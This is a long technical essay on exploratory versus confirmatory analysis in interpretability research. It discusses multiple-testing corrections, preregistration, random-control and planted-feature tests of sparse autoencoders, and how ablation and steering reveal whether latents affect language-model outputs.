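In exploratory analysis, researchers search data for hypotheses. In confirmatory analysis, they fix a hypothesis and a decision rule in advance, then test the hypothesis. *A Perfect Storm*, an In-Mind article on research practices in psychology, cites a 1956 argument by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that statistical tests are valid only in strictly confirmatory research. The article compares researchers who ignore this with the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

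The American statistician John Tukey did much to make exploration respectable. His 1977 book covered graphs and other ways of noticing the unexpected. In *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis*, Gelman (2022), a statistician who uses exploratory methods all the time, does not see exploratory and confirmatory analysis as opposed. *Exploratory analysis and the expected value of experimentation* proposes that good exploration shows how much an experiment on a particular hypothesis would be worth. On that account, exploration belongs largely to what Laudan called the context of pursuit.

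Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012), in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, complained that psychologists almost never committed to an analysis before they saw the data. They could then adjust the analysis until it gave the result they wanted, and readers could not tell how much they had adjusted it. The paper proposed preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they have access to the data.

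Research on statistical and machine-learning methods has a similar problem. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* that most of it is exploratory, although researchers often present it as confirmatory. They add that repeating an exploratory study does not make it confirmatory, because an exploratory study should be designed to miss as little as possible and a confirmatory one to let few false claims through.

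### What each correction does

An invented example shows how the standard corrections compare. Of the 65,536 latents, 200 really are associated with clicks. The test gives each latent a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if none exists. The sample is large enough that each of the 200 has an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.001. Screening at that cut-off gives about 160 true hits and 65 false ones.

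The researcher could test these 225 latents on a second sample of the same size and keep those with p < 0.05. About 158 true hits and 3 false ones would remain. This lenient cut-off is enough because the second test covers 225 latents instead of 65,536.

A Bonferroni correction needs no second sample. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each latent must reach p < 0.00000076. The chance of even one false hit is then at most 5%, but only about 42 of the 200 real associations pass.

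Many researchers would accept a few false hits in exchange for more true ones. They can control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false hits among all hits. To keep this rate at or below 10%, the usual procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.1 \times k / 65{,}536$, and keeps the first $k$ latents. In the example, $k$ is about 149.

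| Procedure | Cut-off for p | Expected true hits (of 200) | Expected false hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 0.001 | 160 | 65 |
| Screening, then a second sample | 0.001, then 0.05 | 158 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00000076 | 42 | 0.05 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | about 0.00023 | 134 | 15 |
| Bonferroni on both samples combined | 0.00000076 | 163 | 0.05 |

Testing on a second sample looks much better than Bonferroni partly because it doubles the data. As the last row shows, a researcher who combines the two samples and applies Bonferroni to every latent does at least as well, and makes very few mistakes despite searching and testing on the same texts.

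### Timing and severity

Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, explains why such a search can be legitimate. For Mayo, what matters is whether a claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. On this view, preregistration is valuable because it helps keep tests severe, so a search that is severe without it is acceptable.

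Mayo's example is a search through a DNA database for someone who matches a sample from a crime scene. The search both identifies the suspect and provides the evidence against them, but that evidence is strong if the test rarely matches the wrong person. With a million profiles and a false-match rate of one in a billion, the expected number of false matches is 0.001, compared with 66 for the latents.

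Devezer and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, show mathematically that researchers may use the same data to form and test a hypothesis, provided that they calculate the error rate for the whole procedure. Suppose someone looks at which of two groups of headlines has the higher average and then tests whether that group really is higher. A cut-off of 1.645 standard errors, which would normally give a false positive 5% of the time, gives one 10% of the time here because the researcher always tests in the favourable direction. Raising the cut-off to 1.96 restores the 5%. Devezer and colleagues also warn that preregistering a bad analysis does not improve it.

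In *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, Rubin and Donkin (2022) propose checking whether the stated reasons for a hypothesis include the result that is supposed to support it, regardless of when the hypothesis was formed. In one of their examples, a researcher preregisters a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem using five questions, but drops one question after finding that its bad wording made the scale unreliable. The unplanned test with four questions is better evidence than the planned one, because the reason for dropping the question had nothing to do with the difference between men and women. Unplanned tests can also uncover a better explanation that nobody had anticipated, so that the final conclusion is more severely tested.

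Rubin and Donkin also accept a hypothesis that someone derives from existing theory after seeing the result, as long as the result plays no part in the derivation. This seems too lenient when the dictionary is large. A researcher with 66 chance hits could probably find published theories that predict several of them, and could write up each derivation without mentioning the hit that prompted it. These hypotheses would fit the data whether or not they were true. To judge the evidence, readers need to know how many candidates the researcher searched, and the written derivations do not include that number.

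Some Bayesians deny that the search affects the evidence. They accept the likelihood principle, which says that data support a hypothesis equally well whether someone thought of it before or after seeing them. Mayo sees a tension between this principle and popular calls for preregistration. But Bayesians can be cautious about hits from a large dictionary because each latent has a low prior probability of a real association. In the example, that probability is only 0.3%. A hit at p < 0.001 raises it to 71%, since 160 of the 225 hits are real.

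Preregistration could help readers see how wide a search was. Researchers usually disclose the size of a dictionary, but often not how many dictionaries, layers and outcomes they tried. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, accepts that preregistration may help readers judge severity as Mayo understands it, but denies that it helps with Popper's version, or when researchers are allowed to depart from their plans.

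### Labels on held-out texts

Movva and colleagues, whose study of headlines the first section described, call their method HypotheSAEs. It relies on a held-out sample, texts set aside before the search. For the headlines, they trained the SAE and selected 20 latents using 8,800 pairs, with another 1,000 pairs for choosing settings. They used the remaining 4,400 pairs only after they had written the labels. GPT-4o-mini read the headlines in those pairs and marked which labels applied. They then fitted a regression that predicted clicks from all 20 sets of marks at once, and counted a label as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025 (0.05/20).

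The final test did not use the training headlines or the latents' activations, but it relied on GPT-4o-mini, which had also scored the candidate labels. If that model consistently misread irony as surprise, for example, the error would affect both the choice of label and the test.

Movva and colleagues use the bound from the first section, which they call a triangle inequality, to justify searching among latents. The bound implies that a good latent with an accurate label yields a good hypothesis. Searching among latents saves a lot of work, because finding their activations takes little compute, whereas a language model would have to read every text to score each possible label. For 200,000 restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues put the cost of their method at about one dollar, against more than 500 dollars for two methods that score labels directly.

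The held-out test is still needed because the inequality concerns true averages, and the search favours latents whose separation happens to be exaggerated in the training texts. In the first section's example, a latent that separated outcomes by 0.20 guaranteed that its label separated them by at least 0.09. If the 0.20 were measured on the training texts and the latent's true separation were only 0.10, the guarantee would no longer hold.

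Movva and colleagues ran the same procedure on restaurant reviews, to predict star ratings, and on speeches in the US Congress, to predict the speaker's party. In each of the three datasets, 15 of the 20 hypotheses were significant, for a total of 45 out of 60. If all 60 had been false, the expected number of significant results would have been 0.15. Three other methods of generating hypotheses produced 24, 23 and 20 significant results under the same test.

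The 15 failures are not all refutations, because the regression includes all the labels together and a label can fail when it mostly repeats information from the others. Some of the successes were new. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about Congress, of which 33 were significant, and 28 remained significant after they accounted for the partisan phrases that an earlier study had identified.

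### Testing every latent at once

Some datasets are too small to split. Economists often ask a few hundred people open-ended questions, sometimes after giving half of them a piece of information to learn what it makes people talk about. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* presents a method for such datasets. The researcher passes each answer through a language model with a ready-made SAE and records which of roughly 10,000 latents are active. For each latent, the researcher then compares the share of answers in which it is active between the two groups.

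The method controls the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. With $k = 1$, the guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's. With $k = 5$ and a level of 5%, the researcher accepts up to four false discoveries but has at most a 5% chance of more. The calculation also uses the correlations between latents, which lets it detect more than Bonferroni does. On data from three published economic studies, the method reproduced some of the original findings, refined others and added new ones.

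A language model labels only the latents that pass, and a classification task on held-out answers then measures how well each label fits. The statistical guarantee therefore covers the latents but not their labels. A claim that information made people mention politics more often depends on both the test of the latent and the quality of its label. Movva and colleagues instead test the label itself. The guarantee also does not cover the choice of dictionary. The paper suggests that trying dictionaries until one gives the desired result would rarely work, because different dictionaries tend to contain similar latents. This is only partly reassuring, given the previous section's findings on random seeds.

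Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate using "knockoffs". A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the outcome. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from a dictionary of 32,768, trained on the small model Pythia-70M, and recorded their activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He then used a regression to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative from the latents and their knockoffs together.

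Each latent's score $W$ is the size of its weight in the regression minus the size of its knockoff's weight. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by a wide margin is therefore an estimate of how many win by a wide margin through luck. The procedure selects all latents with a score of at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest value for which

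$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

Here $t$ was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have scored below their knockoffs by at least that much, since 12/129 is just under 0.1 and 13/129 is just over.

The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs are statistically interchangeable with the latents they copy. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but a latent that is usually off has a very different distribution. Two of the ten highest-scoring latents were active on less than 7% of the sentences, so the true rate of false discoveries could differ from 10%. Choosing the most active latents left out the rarer ones, but it did not bias the test, because the choice was made without regard to sentiment.

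Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents examined carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% do not. The claim about the other 75% does not follow, because a latent can fail the test when the sample is too small or when other latents already carry the same information. Passing the test also does not show that Pythia uses a latent, because the outcome was people's judgements of the reviews, not the model's behaviour.

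### A preregistered study with sealed data

Preregistration is still unusual in research on what networks represent, but *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) shows that it is practical. Modgil trained small networks on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow and asked whether physical quantities organise their internal representations. The project took about 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card. The measurements relied on linear regressions that estimate physical quantities from the representation, on the directions that change most slowly as the flow develops, and on principal components. Modgil did not use a sparse dictionary.

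In each of the three studies, Modgil committed the hypotheses, decision rules and analysis code before opening the test data, and opened the data only once. In the last two, the software would not load the test data unless the preregistration was on record and unaltered. Modgil also recorded a digital fingerprint of every network beforehand, so that nobody could swap in a better one later.

Modgil tags every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. "Confirmatory" means that Modgil fixed the rule in advance and applied it once to the sealed data. "Exploratory" results come from other data, in stages that Modgil chose along the way. "Post hoc" marks any analysis or interpretation that Modgil chose after seeing the results, even if it uses the sealed data. For example, the first study did not support its hypothesis, but dropping one clause from the decision rule would have changed the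 verdict to "partially supported". Modgil reports this as post hoc.

In the second study, Modgil predicted that a certain addition to the training objective would make enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls, less prominent in the representation. The preregistered rule required a correlation to drop by at least 0.20 in each of two types of network. In newly trained networks, it dropped by 0.34 for one type and 0.15 for the other, so the prediction failed for the second type. Networks of that type from the exploratory stage would have passed on the same sealed data, with a drop of 0.26. Testing the exploratory networks on fresh data would not have revealed this failure, because those networks had suggested the hypothesis. For SAEs, the corresponding precaution is to train a new dictionary with a different seed as well as to collect new texts.

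Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, used a similar protocol to study grammatical rules that small language models learn and then lose during training. They too report the predictions that failed. Researchers studying a dictionary could likewise register the latents, their labels, the instructions for marking texts and the cut-off before they open the test set.

### A wrong label that replicates

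Fresh data remove selection dependence, but they do not correct a mistake that recurs in every sample. Devezer and colleagues prove that a false result can have a reproducibility rate arbitrarily close to 100%. In one of their simulations, researchers ignore random errors in their measurements of a cause. As these errors grow, the researchers wrongly conclude in study after study that a large effect is absent.

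A mislabelled latent can behave the same way. Suppose a latent is active on exactly the headlines that withhold information, which make up 20% of the total. Of these, 70% get more clicks than the typical headline, compared with 45% of the others. Also, 60% of the headlines that withhold information express surprise, compared with 5% of the rest. A language model reads the headlines that activate the latent most strongly and labels it "surprise", although surprise has no effect on clicks in this example.

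On any large set of fresh headlines, the latent will again separate 70% from 45%, but this replication does not use the label. The label also passes a test in which someone marks the headlines for surprise, as Movva and colleagues would. About 64% of the headlines that express surprise do better than the typical headline, compared with 47% of those that do not, and this difference will also appear in every large sample.

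The prediction that surprising headlines get more clicks is correct here, and it may be all that a researcher needs. But an editor would gain nothing by adding surprise to a headline, and the latent does not track surprise. A researcher could discover this by also labeling which headlines withhold information. Whether or not they express surprise, 70% of the headlines that withhold information do well, compared with 45% of the others. This comparison would work as well on the original headlines as on new ones.

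Movva and colleagues found milder errors of this kind when they tested their method on Wikipedia articles with known topics. The outcome to predict was whether an article belonged to any of five topics. The method recovered two topics exactly, but it proposed New York State highways when the true topic was roads throughout the Northeast, and historical battles when the true topic was battles since 1800. Labels like these can predict the outcome on new articles because they overlap heavily with the true topics.

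Claims about a network's own units are harder still to correct with more texts, as the weekday example showed.

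## Evidence from random controls and rewritten inputs

Researchers can run the usual tests on a control, a second dictionary that had little chance of learning the model's features. Suppose 90% of the latents in a trained dictionary pass a test. If 30% of the control's latents also pass, a pass triples the odds that a latent reflects something learned. If 85% of them pass, it raises those odds by only about 6%. The trained dictionary's results are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from them alone how much evidence a pass provides.

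### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four designs of SAE on this data: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the highest latent scores across a batch of inputs instead of for each input) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of about 20 active at a time, to match the data.

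When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

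We would expect the bias towards common features from the recovery principle in the theory of atomic features. The failure of the other three designs is more worrying, because it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations moderately well with the wrong directions. Still, 71% is not a very good reconstruction here. The planted directions, at the right strengths, would explain 100% of the variation, although an SAE's simple encoder may be unable to find those strengths. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on artificial data with more structure. With 20 active latents, the designs ranked in the same order on variation explained as on feature recovery, from TopK, the best at 90% explained, to Matryoshka, the worst at 77%. Reconstruction can therefore help to rank dictionaries, even though no score guarantees that the directions are right.

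A latent's direction can also match a planted feature even though the latent does not respond to that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) examined 22 features of a small artificial model that each had a closely matching latent. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained SAE. One cause was that the model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and a latent that lies along the line of both can be active for only one.

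### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs of 73,728 latents with three controls, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. In the "frozen decoder" control, the directions keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only which inputs should activate each latent. The "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction turn by at most about 37 degrees during training. In the "frozen encoder" control, each latent keeps a random rule for scoring inputs, and the SAE learns the directions and the activation thresholds.

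They scored the SAEs on several standard tests. For interpretability, one language model labels a latent and a second uses the label to predict which passages activate the latent. For sparse probing, researchers find the single latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as a profession, and measure how well it classifies new texts. The editing test swaps latent activations between two inputs. A good edit changes only the targeted fact, so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, but still gives French as the language spoken there.

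The best control scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Some of the controls' latents had quite abstract labels, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. The full results for BatchTopK, with about 160 active latents, are more mixed.

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
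|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing.

Each control still trains the parts it does not freeze. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which both decoder controls could still learn. The frozen encoder is a better control for these two tests, and it did worse on both. Its probing score was 0.64, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

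The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can turn each latent's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance of less than 1 in $10^{315}$ of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. They conclude that this control must work without finding the features. But a latent's direction can be informative about a feature without matching it. If a latent starts perpendicular to a feature and turns 37 degrees towards it, their cosine similarity is 0.6, whereas unrelated directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Much of the control's success at editing may therefore come from what it learned. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed a turn of only 18 degrees, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, which is still close to the trained SAE's.

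Editing scores are also easy to misread because an edit with no effect scores 0.5. The score averages how often the intended fact changes, which would be 0 for such an edit, and how often the other facts stay the same, which would be 1. On a later layer of Gemma and on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a control could nearly match them without having any effect. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variation and still scored 0.485.

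Across all the designs, layers and models, the trained SAE explained significantly more variation than the control in 30 of 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each SAE was trained only three times, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that trained and control SAEs perform equally well. Some of the gaps are also about as large as the noise in the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE from the same layer of Gemma. Two single scores had to differ by about 0.035 on one-latent probing, or 0.016 on interpretability, before the difference was reliable.

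The controls therefore show that a good score is weak evidence of having found the model's features, because an SAE with random directions can score nearly as well. They do not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. On probing, where guessing gives 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's earlier success with planted features came from the simplicity of the artificial data. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs", and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three controls alongside it. Other researchers have begun to use such controls. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, compares five SAEs with random decoders with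 five trained ones.

### A perfect dictionary as a control

Testing whether a correct dictionary would pass is just as useful. Chanin built one from artificial data with 16,384 planted features, giving it the true directions and exact activations of the first 4,096. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a popular benchmark that measures how well ablating a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. On real activations, scores on the same benchmark could fall as an SAE trained for longer. Scores on such a test, high or low, are therefore poor evidence of whether a dictionary is correct.

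Probing agreed much better with the truth, but its scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents per concept, nearly every trained SAE classified the planted features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two dictionaries with similar probing scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they match the features. This weakens the case against trained SAEs a little, because they may be further ahead of the controls than their scores suggest, but the test still cannot show that they are.

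### Untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that had activated the latent.

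In the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained originals. The gap was wider for the smallest model, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in single-layer networks. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

This suggests where the good labels come from. An untrained network normally receives the same vector whenever it reads the same word, so its activations indicate which word it is reading. If the inputs are already sparse sums, $x = Dz$, then multiplying them by a random matrix $W$ gives

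$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which is the same sparse sum with different directions. An SAE can find those directions although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that a random network can make its inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect matters more.

Labels for these latents can be correct. For example, a latent may be active on the word "bank" and on little else. But researchers can't infer from an accurate label that the model learned the feature. Claims about texts are not affected, since researchers can test them without the latent.

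Heap and colleagues found that a different measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low. Stability across seeds also separates the two, since Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents in a random GPT-2, even though it still produced labels with high scores. Heap and colleagues state that they have not shown that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Other work supports that caution, since SAEs trained on chess-playing transformers found much more meaningful structure when the transformer was trained than when its weights were random.

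### Latents for reasoning

Random controls are good at exposing weak tests. To check a particular label, researchers can rewrite the input and see how the latent responds. The most thorough study of this kind concerns latents that are supposed to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these latents by comparing step-by-step reasoning texts with ordinary ones and picking the latents whose activity differs most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that step-by-step texts also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that responded only to those words would pass the comparison too.

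They prove that sparsity favours such latents in a simplified case. Suppose the model's activation on a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a verbal cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other perpendicular directions, and it stands for the many ways of wording and ordering the same reasoning. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions, so without a penalty it could reproduce $h$ exactly. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activation, the best code moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops those that were smaller than that. The cue loses only this fixed amount. For the varied part, the theorem gives

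$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. As $k$ grows, the varied part breaks into more and smaller pieces, and the penalty removes nearly all of them.

For example, suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8 for any $k$. The code retains about 50% of the varied part's energy (its squared length) when that part occupies $k = 4$ directions, 15% when it occupies 25, and about 1% when it occupies 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, which can keep only a small share of the varied part unless the number of active latents grows almost as fast as the number of directions.

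The theorem depends heavily on how it represents reasoning. It assumes that the varied part of reasoning has no sparse structure, so a sparse code represents that part badly, as expected. The result would not apply if reasoning consisted of a few recurring steps, each with its own direction. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments. It also clearly illustrates how an SAE's framing could lead researchers to miss something, but it is not evidence that reasoning in real models has the form the theorem assumes.

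### Inserting words

Ma and colleagues ranked latents by how much more active they were on reasoning texts and took the top 100 in each of 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning texts or ranking method. For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few into ordinary web text in several ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or inserting short phrases. They then measured the increase in the latent's average activation, in standard deviations, and kept the largest increase from any insertion method.

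In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The share was between 23% and 66% when counting only increases of at least 0.8 standard deviations. In two models from the older Gemma 2 family, only 1–8% of candidates showed an increase that large.

A large increase in activation counts against the idea that a latent responds to reasoning alone. But almost any latent responds to some words more than others, and inserting those words should make it more active whatever it represents. Inserting "diagnosis" and "symptoms" into a recipe would probably make a latent for medicine more active, and few people would conclude that the latent had nothing to do with medicine. A fair test would compare the increase with those in latents whose labels nobody disputes, such as one for medicine.

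### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Some candidate latents did not respond to inserted words. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these from the main configurations using the language model Gemini 3 Pro. For each latent, Gemini proposed what the latent was detecting. It then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that should not. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half its highest level on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if it activated the latent at less than a twentieth of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

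In the end, it classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature, nor any of 117 from three other models. Many seemed to respond to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given". These descriptions are more accurate than the label "reasoning" and useful to anyone who had planned to rely on it.

The conclusion that none of the latents is a genuine reasoning feature depends on a strict definition. Ma and colleagues require such a feature to be reliably active on reasoning and much less active elsewhere, not to respond to phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and to remain stable under any paraphrase that preserves the logic. A latent could fail this definition and still carry a lot of information about reasoning. If it were active on 95% of reasoning texts and 5% of others, a determined search would probably find three reasoning texts on which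 it was inactive and three other texts on which it was active.

Requiring stability under paraphrase is also a problem because a paraphrase can remove the activity that a latent represents. Take the passage "The answer is 7. Wait, it has to be even, so I must have dropped a term." A paraphrase might read "The answer must be even, which rules out 7." The logic is much the same, but the writer is no longer noticing a mistake, so a latent that represented the noticing should stop activating. Reasoning includes many activities, such as checking, planning and drawing conclusions, and a model might represent each of them without having a single feature for them all. Under the strict definition, latents for these activities would count as failures.

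It would also help to know whether any latent could pass the test. Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict, so a bias toward rejection would affect every result. Researchers could plant a feature that meets the definition in a small model, or run the procedure on a latent for something easier to define, such as French text. Without a known pass, zero passes out of 248 could mean either that the latents are bad or that the test is nearly impossible to pass.

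Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with each of the three highest-ranked latents from one layer, adding twice the latent's maximum activation. They describe the effects as minimal changes or declines, but some of the declines were large. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The lowest score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the intervention may simply have disrupted the model's answers. Determining whether the particular latent mattered would require a comparison with an equally large push in a random direction. Ma and colleagues say that steering is not a reliable way to decide whether a latent represents reasoning.

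### Labels and units

Even with these reservations, hypotheses from a dictionary can clearly fail. Comparing texts suggested that hundreds of latents were about reasoning, but inserting a few words cast serious doubt on many of these interpretations.

However, the rewritten inputs refuted only the label. When "openings such as 'Let's break down'" replaces "reasoning", the new hypothesis is still about the same latent. Rewriting inputs shows what a latent responds to, so it is right to measure the latent's own activity, but this does not compare the latent with any other kind of unit. For example, replacing "Tuesday" with "the day after Monday" would show whether a Tuesday latent responds to the word or the day, but not whether the model represents the days separately or as a circle.

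Random controls have the same limitation, because their units are also single directions. A dictionary trained on the weekdays would easily beat one with random directions. That would be good evidence that training had found something, but not that it had found the right units. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility for reasoning, which a model might spread across many latents or represent nonlinearly. Their tests could then reject every latent even though the model does represent reasoning.

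## Evidence from ablation and steering

A latent that responds to the right texts may still make no difference to what the model writes. To test whether it does, researchers ablate the latent or steer with it and look at the output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use successful steering to confirm a latent's label as well as to control a model. When Ronge and colleagues tried steering Llama 3.1 with public dictionaries, the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

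Ablation and steering tests are partly independent of the dictionary because they measure the model's own output, which can be interpreted without the latent. But the edit usually changes activations along the latent's direction, and an ablation also uses the encoder to determine how much to remove. In the weekday example, ablating the Monday latent erased Monday whether the model had seven day features or one circular variable.

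### Why activations do not determine the effect of an edit

Interventions provide information that activations lack. Suppose two models have the same activations, and two numbers in those activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal on every text anyone has tried. The first model outputs $x_2$ and the second outputs $x_1$. Their outputs are identical on all those texts, so no correlation between activations and outputs can distinguish the models. But adding 1 to $x_1$ leaves the first model's output unchanged and raises the second's by 1.

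Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Let $H$ be the activation, $F(H)$ the log-probability of some answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activation. For small changes, the average effect is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right],$$

where the gradient $\nabla F(H)$ measures how sensitive the answer is to each number in the activation. Texts reveal how $F$ behaves only along directions in which natural activations vary. If the average edit leaves those directions, then the same observations are compatible with every value of $\alpha$, positive or negative, unless the researcher assumes something further about $F$. No correlation, statistical test or classifier trained on the activations can fill this gap. The gradient can, and researchers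 who have the model can compute it with one backward pass per prompt.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked latents by a statistical measure of how important their activity is for predicting the answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 35.3%. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both effects closely. They picked the example afterwards, using a rule that required a favourable contrast, so it illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it.

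Guo and colleagues ablated single latents in four pairs of model and SAE, covering GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They compared the results with predictions from the gradient and from a linear probe, which turns the correlation between a latent's direction and the answer into a predicted change. The gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

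The second figure, 17%, looks worse than guessing because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there. Probes that averaged over all the tokens rarely had this problem. Their predictions had the opposite sign to the gradient's in about 16% of cases on Llama and in 34–54% on the other three models, where they were not much better than chance. Correlation is therefore a poor guide to what an ablation will do, though not as poor as the 17% figure suggests.

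The gradient has limits too, because it describes the effect of small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered with a latent at its highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the response correctly for nearly all latents. At five times that strength, the actual response differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents.

This work strongly supports intervening, but it does not favour the dictionary's units over other directions. The output has a derivative along every direction in activation space, including those that no dictionary contains. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output $F$ by about $\varepsilon\, d^{\top}\nabla F$, so any direction that is not perpendicular to the gradient has some effect. If the output depends only on the activation's component along $u$, then a small step along a direction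 with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $u$ has about 60% of the effect of an equal step along $u$.

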